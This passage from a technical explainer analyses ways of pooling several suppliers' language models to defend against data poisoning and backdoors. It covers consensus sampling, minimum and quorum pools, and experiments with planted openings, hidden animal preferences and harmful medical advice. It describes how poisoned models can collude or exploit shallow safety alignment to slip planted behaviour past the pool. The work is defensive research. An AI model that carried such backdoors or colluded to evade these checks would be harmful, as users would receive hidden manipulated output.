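The 33 percent was set by the experiment's design, which made one source in three bad. With only 30 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for each zero result runs up to 12 percent.

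Most of this result follows from the setup. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was 1. The poisoned source gave its own image probability 1 and every other image probability 0. With $s = 2$, the software accepts an ordinary image with probability 3/4 and almost never accepts a poisoned one. It draws an ordinary image two times in three, so half of all tries succeed. The expected abstention rates after one, two, three and four tries are therefore 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent, which is consistent with the results for such a small sample. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It confirms that the calculation works on real image models, but it does not show how the algorithm would perform with clean models from different developers or against an attacker who spreads the hidden message over many likely images.

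### Can one get rid of abstention?

In *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (July 2026), Cui, Fu and colleagues object that a system that abstains so often isn't very useful. They also argue that poisoned models can exploit the weakness mentioned earlier by colluding to give safe answers very low probability.

The collusion argument is correct as far as it goes, but it compares only acceptance probabilities. What matters to the user is how often the software returns an answer, and that is $g_s(y)$. Colluding models can't raise this above the clean average for an unwanted answer. They can only lower it for good answers, which causes more abstention and raises the unwanted share of the remaining answers. By the counting bound above, this share is at most

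$$\frac{s}{2s - n} \cdot \frac{\text{average clean risk}}{\Delta(S)}.$$

When the clean models are identical, collusion can therefore raise X from 1 percent to at most 1.33 percent if one model in five is poisoned and $s = 4$, or to at most 3 percent if two are poisoned and $s = 3$. The attack becomes serious when the clean models overlap very little, because dividing by $\Delta(S)$ then allows a much larger share.

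Cui and colleagues propose an alternative, reliable consensus sampling, that always returns an answer. It starts the same way but records the rejected answers. If all $R$ tries fail, it enters a "trace phase", in which it shortlists up to $s$ rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each shortlisted answer, it adds up the $n - s$ largest probabilities that the models gave, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

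This is an odd way to choose, because consensus sampling discards the $n - s$ largest probabilities in case they come from poisoned models. With $R = 1$, the algorithm has only one rejected answer to choose from, so it always returns its first draw and is identical to the linear pool. The next table shows X as a share of all requests, with the strongly poisoned model as one of five and $s = 4$.

| R | Consensus sampling, X | Consensus sampling, abstains | Reliable consensus sampling, X |
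|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 24.7% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Most of the answers the software rejects are X, because the clean models give it low values. Whenever X is on the shortlist, the trace phase picks it because one model gives it 0.999. More tries help only because they make the trace phase rarer.

The paper's proof has the same weak point. It bounds the risk by $R$ times the average clean risk plus $(1-Z)^R \rho$, where $\rho$ is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. For the second term to be negligible, $R$ has to be much larger than $1/Z$, but the proof relies only on $Z$ being above zero and $R$ growing with a security parameter. If $Z$ is one in a million and $R$ is 17, the software enters the trace phase almost every time.

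The term is far from negligible in the paper's own experiments. Ordinary consensus sampling abstained on 72 to 83 percent of requests on average, and its abstention rate equals the chance of entering the trace phase. The proof would therefore need to show that $\rho$ is small, but it gives no such limit. The optimality theorem also rules out a general solution, because an algorithm that never abstains can't have a worst-case ratio below $1/Z$.

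Cui and colleagues built the clean models for their experiments from the probabilities three Qwen models gave on two collections of harmful requests. They altered these probabilities to simulate poisoned models, and ran 8,000 repetitions. Their main measure, the "safe rate", is the share of requests for which a clean model wrote the final answer, so an abstention counts as a failure. The share answered by a poisoned model is 100 percent minus the safe rate and the abstention rate.

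| Setting | Consensus sampling: clean / abstains / poisoned | Reliable consensus sampling: clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half poisoned | 20.4% / 71.8% / 7.8% | 82.9% / 17.1% |
| Half poisoned | 15.8% / 72.5% / 11.7% | 81.5% / 18.5% |
| Colluding poisoned models | 1.5% / 83.0% / 15.6% | 67.9% / 32.1% |

The paper reports this as a large gain in safety, but the new algorithm returned about twice as many answers per request from poisoned models in the first and last settings. If an abstention is harmless and a hidden vulnerability isn't, the new algorithm is less safe in those settings.

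The new algorithm compares better if one counts only the answers that users receive. Clean models wrote 83 percent of its answers when fewer than half the models were poisoned, compared with 72 percent for consensus sampling. Under collusion, the figures were 68 and 9 percent. So in these simulations the trace phase picked out clean models more often than a random choice would when half the models were poisoned. It might do much worse against a poisoned model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as in the five-model example.

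Which model wrote an answer is also a doubtful measure of harm. Consensus sampling is most likely to accept a poisoned model's answer when the clean models were about as likely to write it, and such an answer is probably harmless. The experiments didn't assess whether the answers themselves were harmful.

Cui and colleagues also describe two extensions. In one, the software flips a coin after $R$ failed tries to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase, which gives up some safety for fewer abstentions. In the other, when someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the software stops using, for similar tasks, the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In the simulations, about 90 percent of the models this method identified were unsafe. This could help against bad advice that users eventually report, but the software can't learn from a hidden message or vulnerability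 that nobody finds.

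## Should models be pooled one token at a time or over whole answers?

Consensus sampling pools whole answers, while most systems that combine language models pool one token at a time. The same rule can give very different results at the two levels.

Suppose a clean model and a poisoned model each begin half their answers with "Drink" and the other half with "Try". After "Drink", both always write "water". After "Try", the clean model writes "tea" with probability 0.99 and "cola" with probability 0.01, and the poisoned model reverses these probabilities. The table shows how often each pool produces "Try cola" when the two models have equal weight.

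| Pool | Token by token | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25% | 25% |
| Logarithmic | 25% | 8.3% |
| Minimum | 25% | 1.0% |

When pooling one token at a time, all three pools choose "Try" half the time, because the models agree on it, and then split evenly between tea and cola. When pooling whole answers, the minimum and logarithmic pools give little weight to "Try tea" and "Try cola", because each is very unlikely under one of the models, and rescaling moves most of the probability to "Drink water". These two pools can therefore avoid an opening that leads to a disagreement, but only if they pool whole answers.

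Chan and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and multiplied the two sets of probabilities, which amounts to a logarithmic pool at a temperature of 0.5. Multiplying them token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan.", because "a" is a likely next token under both prompts. As a check, they scored the same 200 completions under a prompt that asked for a favorite physicist and author. The whole-answer probabilities correlated with these scores at 0.958, compared with only 0.090 for the token-by-token probabilities.

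They also pooled pairs of newer models, or one model under two prompts, on tasks such as arithmetic and database queries. With the minimum and logarithmic pools, but not the linear pool, accuracy mostly rose as their sampling method came closer to the true whole-answer pool. None of these models was poisoned, so this is evidence about answer quality rather than safety.

### How a linear pool shifts its weights

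For the linear pool, the choice of level matters in a different way. Write $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If one pools whole answers and then works out what this implies for the next token, the result is

$$p_{\text{lin}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i' \, p_i(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad w_i' = \frac{w_i \, p_i(y_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j \, p_j(y_{<t})}.$$

Any evidence shifts the weights in a linear pool this way. Here the evidence is the text so far, so a model gains weight if it predicted that text well. Suppose one of five equally weighted models always begins with a planted phrase, and the clean models give the phrase's first token a probability of 0.01. Once that token appears, the poisoned model's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.96. If the second token is equally unlikely under the clean models, the weight reaches 0.9996 once it appears, and the rest of the text comes almost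 entirely from the poisoned model.

Now suppose the phrase has ten tokens and the clean models would never write any of them. Over whole answers, the linear pool produces the phrase one time in five, whenever it picks the poisoned model. With fixed weights at each token, the pool has to pick the poisoned model ten times in a row to produce the phrase, which has a probability of $0.2^{10}$, or about 1 in 10 million.

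This advantage disappears if the planted behavior is short. Suppose the poisoned model inserts a brand name wherever it fits, and a typical answer has ten such places. Averaging over whole answers puts the brand in 20 percent of answers. Averaging token by token gives the poisoned model a new one-in-five chance at each place, so the brand appears in 89 percent of answers.

### What the axioms explain

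To get next-token probabilities from a pooled distribution over whole answers, we condition on the text so far and then add up the probabilities of all answers that continue with the same token. Conditioning is a Bayesian update with a likelihood of 1 for answers that begin with that text and 0 for all others, so an externally Bayesian pooling rule gives the same result whether we condition before or after pooling. A rule that satisfies marginalization likewise gives the same result whether we add up the probabilities before or after pooling.

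The linear pool satisfies marginalization but not external Bayesianity. It gives the first token the same probability at both levels, but the two levels can diverge from the second token onward as the weights change. The logarithmic pool satisfies external Bayesianity but not marginalization. In the drinks example, tea and cola are equally likely after "Try" at either level, but the chance of writing "Try" at all falls from 50 percent when pooling one token at a time to 17 percent when pooling whole answers. The minimum and median pools fail both axioms. Only dictatorship satisfies both, so no useful rule always gives the same results at the two levels.

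### Clean models can finish what a poisoned one starts

The figure of 1 in 10 million assumes that the clean models give every token of the phrase a low probability. That may not hold, because a model continues the text so far regardless of what produced it. Once the phrase has begun, even the clean models may give its remaining tokens a high probability.

Suppose the clean models never write the first token of the phrase, but give each of the nine later tokens probability $c$ once the phrase has begun. With fixed weights, the linear pool then writes the full phrase with probability $0.2 \times (0.2 + 0.8c)^9$.

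| c | Chance of the full phrase, token by token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 470,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 11 |

The whole-answer figure stays at 1 in 5 throughout, because the clean models never start the phrase.

There is good evidence that $c$ can be high even for harmful text. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. As the researchers supplied longer openings to harmful answers, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 percent. Supplying the opening of a refusal had the opposite effect on the Llama base model, which gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the test requests,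 but to only 2.1 percent when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

These models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the pattern as a known property of current models. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They measured the probability that two Llama base models gave to each next token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both kinds of text, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off at around 0.5. Training changes a prediction very little if the model already gives it a very high probability. The base model can already complete a refusal once it has begun, so most of the learning happens at the opening.

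This isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages increased the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 on its scale, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal states contain information about harm even deep into an answer. If the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted there, the internal state at that point can be used to tell harmful text from harmless text, and this works better as the answer gets longer. But a pooling rule uses only next-token probabilities, so this information helps only if it affects them.

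A bad opening can do more harm under the minimum pool than under the linear pool. In the main five-model example, the minimum pool gives the planted token X a probability of 9.1 percent. Suppose X begins a ten-token phrase, and that after X the clean models give each later token 0.5 while the poisoned model gives it 0.999. At each step, the minimum score is 0.5 for the phrase's next token and at most 0.001 for all other tokens together. After rescaling, the phrase continues with a probability of 99.8 percent per step, so all ten tokens appear in 8.9 percent of answers. If the models are pooled over whole answers instead, the phrase's score can't exceed the clean models' probability for the entire phrase, $0.01 \times 0.5^9$, or about 2 in 100,000. Rescaling raises this to about 0.02 percent if the models agree about how to continue after A and B.

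Pooling whole answers greatly helps the minimum pool here, because the low probability that the clean models gave the first token still counts at the tenth. It hurts the linear pool, because the poisoned model's high probability for the first token also carries forward.

If safety depends so much on the opening, one might pool only the first few tokens. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this on models that had no safety training or had lost it through fine-tuning. It averaged such a model's probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model for the first few tokens, then let the unsafe model continue alone. Llama-3.1-8B by itself refused 17.5 percent of the harmful requests in a standard test set. The method also tries several openings and picks the safest result, which raised refusals to 30.4 percent without any further pooling. Pooling three tokens raised them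 to 92.7 percent.

The method didn't always work so well. After six pooled tokens, a mathematics model began with a refusal but then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues pooled twenty tokens for that model. On a harder set of disguised requests, the average refusal rate across five models was only 21 percent, barely above the rate without pooling. Pooling also made Llama refuse more harmless requests, with refusals on one set rising from 5.6 to 40 percent. The developers here knew which model was safe, but a developer who can't tell which suppliers are poisoned wouldn't know that.

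### Overlap shrinks as answers get longer

The main objection to pooling whole answers is that even clean models may have almost no overlap on a long one. The smaller of two numbers is never more than their geometric mean, so the overlap of two models is at most the sum of the geometric means over all answers. If the next-token probabilities are the same at every position, this sum is a product of identical factors. For answers of $T$ tokens,

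$$\Delta \le b^{\,T}, \qquad b = \sum_v \sqrt{p_1(v)\,p_2(v)}.$$

The factor $b$ is 1 only if the models are identical, so otherwise the overlap shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer. Suppose that at every step one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Then $b$ is 0.98, and the models overlap by 0.8 on a single token. On a hundred tokens the overlap is about 4 percent (the upper bound from $b$ is 13 percent). On a thousand it is below two in a billion, so consensus sampling would almost always abstain.

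In real text, though, many tokens are nearly certain given the ones before them, and these barely reduce the overlap. Nearly all the loss comes from tokens where several choices are plausible, so a long piece of formulaic code may have more overlap than a short poem.

Pooling token by token avoids the abstentions because the rule rescales at every step. However, the cost appears elsewhere. If $Z_t$ is the overlap of the models' predictions at position $t$, the token-by-token minimum pool guarantees only that

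$$p_{\text{min}}(y) \le p_c(y) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{Z_t}$$

for any clean model $c$. With an overlap of 0.8 at each of a hundred tokens, an answer could be about five billion times as likely as under the clean model.

### Lessons from copyright protection

This problem has already come up in research on copying. CP-Δ, a copyright method that Vyas and colleagues proposed in 2023, pools two models by taking the minimum or the geometric mean of their probabilities. Each protected work is in only one model's training data. Suppose each model has memorized a different text and recites it half the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. Pooling whole answers with either rule eliminates both memorized texts, because each text has probability zero under one of the models.

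CP-Δ was tested token by token on two small language models because a whole-answer pool couldn't be sampled directly. With 350 million parameters per model, the minimum pool's guarantee loosened by an average of 0.228 bits per token, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 85 percent. With 125 million parameters per model, it loosened by 0.508 bits, so the larger models agreed more.

At 0.228 bits per token, the pool can make a 100-token passage 7 million times as likely as it is under a model that never saw it. This may be acceptable for copying, because such a model gives a typical passage more than 3 bits per token, or a probability of about 1 in $2^{320}$ for 100 tokens, and a factor of 7 million hardly changes that. But bad medical advice can be worded in countless ways, so a clean model's total probability of giving it need not fall with length. If that probability is 1 in 1,000,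 a factor of 7 million makes the guarantee useless because the upper bound exceeds 1.

The token-by-token version was also weak in practice. In *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on separate sets of 3,000 examples, long enough that each model memorized its own set. They compared their own method, CP-Fuse, with CP-Δ, which used the geometric mean with fixed weights. The table gives the average length, in characters, of the exact copies in the worst 5 percent of cases. Each range covers the two sets.

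| Method | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, on its own set | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 |
| One model, on the other set | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 |
| CP-Δ, token by token | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 |
| CP-Fuse | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 |

CP-Δ shortened the copies considerably but still reproduced long passages of code and abstracts. CP-Fuse's results were close to those in the second row, which shows how much text matches by coincidence. CP-Fuse's code passed about as many tests as the original models' code.

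CP-Fuse also works one token at a time, but it takes account of the text so far. At each step it chooses the next-token distribution $p$ that minimizes the larger of two numbers, one for each model:

$$\max_{i \in \{1,2\}} \left[ \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_i(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) + \log \frac{P(y_{<t})}{p_i(y_{<t})} \right],$$

where $P(y_{<t})$ is the probability that CP-Fuse itself gave to the text so far. The solution is a weighted geometric mean whose weights change from token to token. If the first model found the text much more likely than the second did, as it would in the middle of a passage it had memorized, the weight moves to the second model. Abad and colleagues prove that this continues until the text is equally likely under both models, on average, or until the pool simply copies the second model.

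CP-Fuse shifts weight toward the model that gave the answer so far a lower probability, whereas the linear pool over whole answers gives more weight to models that predicted the text well. CP-Fuse's approach suits preventing copying, where the danger comes from whichever model has memorized the text. But it would be risky with a poisoned model. If the answer so far were ordinary and the poisoned model had given it a tiny probability, CP-Fuse would shift weight to that model. If the gap between the models' probabilities were large enough, it would copy the poisoned model's next-token distribution exactly. The experiments included no hostile models, so they didn't test this.

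### What if the models agree in meaning but not in wording?

Pooling is difficult at both levels when clean models say the same thing in different words. "Drink some water" and "Have a glass of water" start with different tokens, and they count as different outcomes when whole answers are pooled.

Merging equivalent wordings before pooling restored the median pool's protection in an earlier example, but it works only for short answers, because nobody can list all the wordings of a long one. Merging never lowers the overlap between two models, because the smaller of their total probabilities for a meaning is at least the sum of the smaller probabilities for each wording. If one model always uses one wording and the other always uses an equivalent one, merging raises their overlap from 0 to 1.

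Narang and colleagues propose semantic smoothing, which looks a few tokens ahead for agreement in meaning. Before each token, the software does the following:

1. Each model writes several short continuations of the text so far. These serve only for comparison, and the user never sees them.
2. An encoder, a separate model that turns text into a list of numbers, represents each continuation so that similar meanings have similar numbers.
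3. For each continuation, the software finds the most similar ones from the other models and discards matches below a similarity threshold.
4. Each remaining match adds some probability to the first token of the other model's continuation. The amount depends on how similar the two continuations are and how likely the model found its own.
5. The software rescales each model's probabilities and applies the usual pooling rule.

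In symbols, if model $i$ wrote the continuation $r$ and another model wrote the matching continuation $s$, the match adds

$$\lambda \, \rho_i(r) \, K(r, s) \, G(r, s)$$

to model $i$'s probability for the first token of $s$. Here $\rho_i(r)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities model $i$ gave to the tokens of $r$, $K$ divides the support among the matches in favor of the closest, $G$ applies the threshold, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength.

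For example, suppose one model would label a joke "Joke" and the other would label it "Humor". Each assigns probability 0.9 to its own label, 0.001 to the other's label and 0.099 to ending the answer. The minimum pool ends the answer 98 percent of the time, even though each model alone would add a joke about 90 percent of the time. If the two labels match perfectly and $\lambda = 1$, smoothing adds 0.9 to each model's probability for the other's label. After rescaling, both models give each label a probability of about 0.47, and the minimum pool writes one of the labels 95 percent of the time.

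The published test closely resembles this example. Data from two suppliers taught the models to end their answers with a joke, labeled "Joke:" in one supplier's data and "Humor:" in the other's. Each supplier also planted its own unwanted opening, "Eagle:" or "Topaz:". Narang and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 32 prompts.

| Method | Answers with a joke label | Answers with a planted opening |
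|---|---|---|
| Minimum pool | 5 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Minimum pool with smoothing | 111 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Base-relative minimum with smoothing | 77 of 128 | 0 of 128 |

Smoothing recovered most of the shared behavior and still kept out the planted openings. But the test was easy because the two labels are near-synonyms, the software standardized them before matching, and the planted openings were unrelated to each other. If two suppliers had planted advertising for different brands of cola, smoothing might have counted those as agreement. An attacker could also try to produce text that the encoder rates as similar to a clean answer but that differs in one crucial detail, such as the dose of a drug. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test suppliers who adapt their data to the pooling rule, and that more varied wording would require choosing the encoder and the threshold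 more carefully.

### Models that divide text differently

Copies of one base model share a vocabulary, but models from different developers usually don't. One model may encode "Drinking" as a single token while another splits it into "Drink" and "ing", so their next-token probabilities cover different sets of tokens.

Pooling whole answers avoids most of this problem, because each model can score the finished text using its own tokens. A model can usually produce the same text through several token sequences, so an exact score would add up the probabilities of all of them. To pool during generation, Chan and colleagues convert each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, the small unit in which computers store text. This gives all the models the same possible outcomes, but it takes more steps and requires an approximation.

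Chawla and colleagues use a quicker method. They turn the safe model's 50 most likely tokens into text and look up each piece in the other model's vocabulary. Between model families, about 12 percent of the tokens had no single equivalent, and the default version dropped them. Any token outside the translated list gets no probability, which creates the same accidental veto as a service that reports only the most likely tokens. Here, the veto can also happen just because the models split words differently.

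Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, found that severe disagreement about individual tokens often comes from such mismatches. Reducing the influence of those tokens improved accuracy on ordinary tasks. In a defense against poisoning, it would be better to remove the mismatches before pooling, because a pooling rule can't distinguish a disagreement about spelling from a disagreement about what to say.

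## What happened when pooling was tried on models with planted behaviors?

Narang and colleagues tested token-by-token pooling on copies of one base model that had learned planted behaviors. Their method, multi-source consensus distillation, has three steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes one copy of the base model on each supplier's data.
2. For the prompts in that data, the software throws away the supplied answers and writes new ones, token by token, from the copies' pooled predictions.
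3. The developer trains a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new answers.

The third step reduces the computation needed for each token. Pooling four models takes four evaluations, or five if the rule also needs the base model, while the student takes one. Narang and colleagues measured both the pool and the student in most experiments, so we can see how much of the result comes from each.

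### The base-relative minimum in full

Two of the rules in these experiments are the minimum pool and the quorum rule. The third, the base-relative minimum, compares each fine-tuned model with the base model $p_0$. Its score for a token is

$$s_\Delta(v) = \begin{cases} p_0(v) + \min_i \,[\,p_i(v) - p_0(v)\,] & \text{if every model raises } v, \\ p_0(v) - \min_i \,[\,p_0(v) - p_i(v)\,] & \text{if every model lowers } v, \\ p_0(v) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

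and the rule then rescales the scores to sum to one.

In one of the earlier three-token examples, two sources raise the first token from its base probability of 0.10 to 0.50 and 0.38, so the rule keeps the smaller increase, for a score of 0.38. The sources move each of the other two tokens in opposite directions, so those scores return to their base probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60. Dividing the three scores by their total of 1.28 gives final probabilities of 0.297, 0.234 and 0.469.

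Narang and colleagues describe the changes as differences in probability in their main text, but as differences in log-probability in their medical experiment. The two versions give identical scores because the base probability cancels out, leaving the probability given by whichever model moved least from the base. In the example, the sources multiply the first token's probability by 5 and by 3.8, and the smaller factor again gives 0.38.

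With two sources, the score is the median of three probabilities, one from each source and one from the base model. With $n$ sources, it is the median of their $n$ probabilities and $n-1$ copies of the base model's probability. With four sources, three of the seven values come from the base model, so a single clean source gives the clean values a majority. This is why the earlier bound on this rule needs only one clean model. But if the base model has a flaw, it persists if even one source fails to correct it.

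### Planted openings and shared jokes

The simplest experiment had two suppliers. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, wrote 1,000 answers to everyday instructions for each supplier. All of the first supplier's answers opened with a line starting "Eagle:", and all of the second's opened with a line starting "Topaz:". Both suppliers' answers ended with a line starting "Joke:", which stands in for the skill the developer wants.

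Narang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, then sampled ten answers to each of 32 new prompts from the minimum pool. It kept the joke line in 305 of 320 answers and never wrote either opening. (They counted the label and didn't judge whether the jokes were funny.)

The minimum works here even though both models are poisoned, because each is clean with respect to the other's planted opening word. Suppose each model gives its own planted word a probability of 0.9999, all ordinary openings together 0.0001, and the other model's word one in 100 million. If the models agree about the ordinary openings, the minimum scores are 0.0001 for those together and one in 100 million for each planted word. After rescaling, one of the two planted words appears in only 0.02 percent of answers. Both models give the ordinary openings little probability, but each gives the other's planted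 word even less.

Consensus sampling pools whole answers. With these made-up numbers, the two models would overlap by at most 0.0001, so nearly every try would fail. This may be why the algorithm abstained on all 64 requests in this experiment, even though Narang and colleagues allowed 64 tries for each.

Narang and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight suppliers, each with its own planted opening and all with the joke. The minimum kept the joke in 117 of 128 answers, compared with 122 for a quorum of three, and neither rule produced a planted opening. The minimum's result surprised them, because any one model can block the joke under that rule, so adding suppliers might be expected to remove it. They then checked the probabilities just after the main part of an answer. The models that gave the joke little probability there had usually spread the rest thinly over many tokens instead of putting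 it on the end-of-text marker. The joke therefore still had the largest minimum score, and rescaling restored its probability.

### When one supplier leaves out the skill

The minimum pool loses the joke completely if one supplier teaches its model to stop before it. Narang and colleagues tested this with four suppliers that had different planted openings, deleting the joke line from all 1,000 of the fourth supplier's answers. The minimum pool kept the joke in 0 of 128 answers, while a quorum of three kept it in 104. Neither rule produced a planted opening.

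For example, suppose three models give the joke 0.95 and the end marker 0.05 once the main answer is complete, while the fourth gives them 0.001 and 0.99. The minimum scores are 0.001 and 0.05, so the joke appears 2 percent of the time under the minimum rule. The third-largest scores are 0.95 and 0.05, so it appears 95 percent of the time under the quorum rule. With the minimum rule, the fourth model blocks the skill as effectively as an attacker's would, even though its supplier had no bad intent and its answers were sensible.

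The threshold $q$ has to be higher than the number of suppliers that share any one unwanted behavior, but no higher than the number that teach the skill. In this experiment, each planted opening had one supplier and the joke had three, so $q$ could be 2 or 3. A real developer would have to guess both supplier counts.

Narang and colleagues also define a base-relative quorum. With four sources and $q = 3$, it changes the base probability only if at least three sources move it in the same direction. The result is the median of the four source probabilities and the base probability, so the base model supplies one of the five values, compared with three of seven under the base-relative minimum.

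### Preferences hidden in numbers

A planted opening is easy to see in the training data, and a filter could have removed it. The next experiment used subliminal learning. Narang and colleagues gave the base model a hidden instruction to prefer pandas or eagles, had it write lists of numbers, and kept only the lists that didn't name the animal. One supplier's data combined joke examples with the panda lists, and the other's combined them with the eagle lists.

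The experiment used ten questions about favorite animals, each asked many times, to compare the base model, the base-relative minimum pool and a student trained on that pool's answers.

| | Names a panda | Names an eagle | Keeps the joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92 of 2,000 | 357 of 1,800 | not part of this comparison |
| Base-relative minimum | 86 of 2,000 | 385 of 1,800 | 5,651 of 6,400 |
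| Student | 103 of 2,000 | 352 of 1,800 | 5,515 of 6,400 |

The measure of harm adds up any increases over the base model and ignores decreases. It comes to 1.56 percentage points for the pool and 0.55 for the student, both small enough to be due to chance. The student's result is also reassuring because its training answers came from models with hidden preferences, which it could have picked up just as the suppliers' models had picked them up from the numbers.

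Consensus sampling rarely abstained on these questions, presumably because the answers are short, but it retained more of the animal preference than the base-relative minimum did. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, so if Nief and colleagues are right that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, the experiment provides little evidence about suppliers' models whose weights have all been trained.

### Four medical models with one, two or three bad ones

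The most informative experiment varied how many models shared the same harmful behavior. It started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. The wanted skill was interpreting short commands from the MASSIVE dataset. Given a request to set an alarm, for example, the model has to identify what the user wants (the intent) and details such as the time. The unwanted behavior was giving harmful medical advice.

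Narang and colleagues trained six models on the same 1,122 commands and the same 7,049 medical questions. The answers to those questions were bad for three models and benign for the other three. Within each group, the models differed only in the random seed used for training. On their own, the bad models gave harmful advice in 39, 46 and 44 of 80 test answers, the benign models in 3, 5 and 2, and the base model in 1. When asked for the quickest way to improve one's health, one bad model recommended severe calorie restriction in place of exercise. All five of its answers to that question were harmful.

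Narang and colleagues then combined four models at a time. For comparison, they averaged the four models' weight changes into one model and trained another on all the suppliers' data. Another language model, gpt-5-mini, judged the advice without being told which method had produced it.

| Method | 1 bad, 3 benign | 2 bad, 2 benign | 3 bad, 1 benign | Correct intents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quorum of three | 1 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 36 of 80 | 86–88% |
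| Minimum pool | 8 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 87–88% |
| Base-relative minimum | 3 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 3 of 80 | 87% |
| Averaged weights | 5 of 80 | 19 of 80 | 29 of 80 | 87% |
| Pooled training data | 17 of 80 | 19 of 80 | 34 of 80 | 85–86% |

The base model identified 66 percent of intents correctly, so every method kept nearly all of the skill. The methods differ mainly in how much harm remains. Pooling the training data did poorly even with only one bad supplier, at 17 of 80. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that a larger share of clean data does little to reduce the effect of poisoned data.

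#### Why quorum and minimum cross

The quorum rule did better than the minimum with one bad model, equally well with two, and much worse with three, almost exactly as the two-sided veto predicts.

The bad models are nearly identical to each other, and so are the benign ones, because models within each group differ only in their seeds. If the models within each group were exactly identical, the third-largest of the four probabilities would always come from a benign model when one model is bad, and from a bad model when three are. The quorum pool should therefore behave like the models in the majority. With two of each, the third-largest probability is also the smallest, so the quorum and minimum pools should be the same. The minimum pool shouldn't depend on the number of bad models, as long as there is at least one of each kind.

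The results are close to all four predictions. With one bad model, the quorum pool gave 1 bad answer, while the benign models gave 2 to 5 each. With three bad models, it gave 36, while the bad models gave 39 to 46 each. With two bad and two benign models, the quorum pool and the minimum both gave 13. The minimum gave 8 with one bad model and 13 with three, a rise that could easily be chance.

The minimum produced 8 bad answers with only one bad model in the pool, likely because that model's low probabilities for careful phrases blocked them. The minimum also removes probability wherever the benign models disagree about wording, which could explain the result instead. A pool of only benign models would distinguish between these explanations, but every combination in the experiment included at least one bad model.

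#### How much can 16 prompts show?

The 80 answers came from only 16 prompts, five to each. Answers to the same prompt tend to go wrong together, as in the calorie example, so the minimum's 8 bad answers could have come from just two prompts. Narang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole prompts. With one bad model, the 95 percent intervals for the share of bad answers overlap, at 0 to 4 percent for the quorum rule and 2.5 to 20 percent for the minimum. With three, they don't overlap, at 31 to 60 percent and 6 to 29 percent. So the quorum rule's failure with three bad models is well established, but its advantage with one is plausible mostly because the theory predicts it.

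The quorum rule also failed on a different set of questions, most of which had nothing to do with health. The judge counted broadly misaligned answers, such as advice to vandalize a neighbor's property. Out of 320 answers, the quorum rule's count rose from 3 with one bad model to 41 with three. The base-relative minimum's counts were 4, 3 and 5 with one, two and three bad models.

The base-relative minimum also clearly outperformed averaged weights and pooled data with three bad models. Its rate of bad medical advice was 32.5 percentage points lower than with averaged weights (interval 19 to 47.5) and 39 points lower than with pooled data. Its lead over the ordinary minimum is less certain in any one column, though its rate was lower in all three.

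None of these intervals includes uncertainty from the choice of suppliers. The benign and bad models were trained on the same questions and on paired answers, so they probably overlapped far more than models from four unrelated companies would. The base model was also nearly free of the unwanted behavior, which is the best case for a rule that falls back on the base model.

The fallback made the model slightly less accurate on the details of commands, which the intent scores don't measure. When a command counted as correct only if the model got both the intent and every detail right, the base-relative minimum scored 213 to 215 out of 360, compared with 223 to 231 for the ordinary minimum and 107 for the base model.

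#### Pooling whole medical answers

Consensus sampling with $s = 1$, which assumes only one clean model, gave no bad advice in any of the three combinations. But it answered only 2, 1 and 1 of the 80 medical requests, too few to judge its safety. It returned 321 to 326 of 360 on the commands, where the output is short and has a fixed format.

With one bad model and the correct setting of $s = 3$, only one of the 78 medical answers was bad. The quorum rule got the same result, and it works similarly, taking the second smallest probability instead of averaging the three smallest. Narang and colleagues ran $s = 3$ only on this combination, so they didn't test what happens when a developer overestimates the number of clean models.

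### Five bad sources and one benign one

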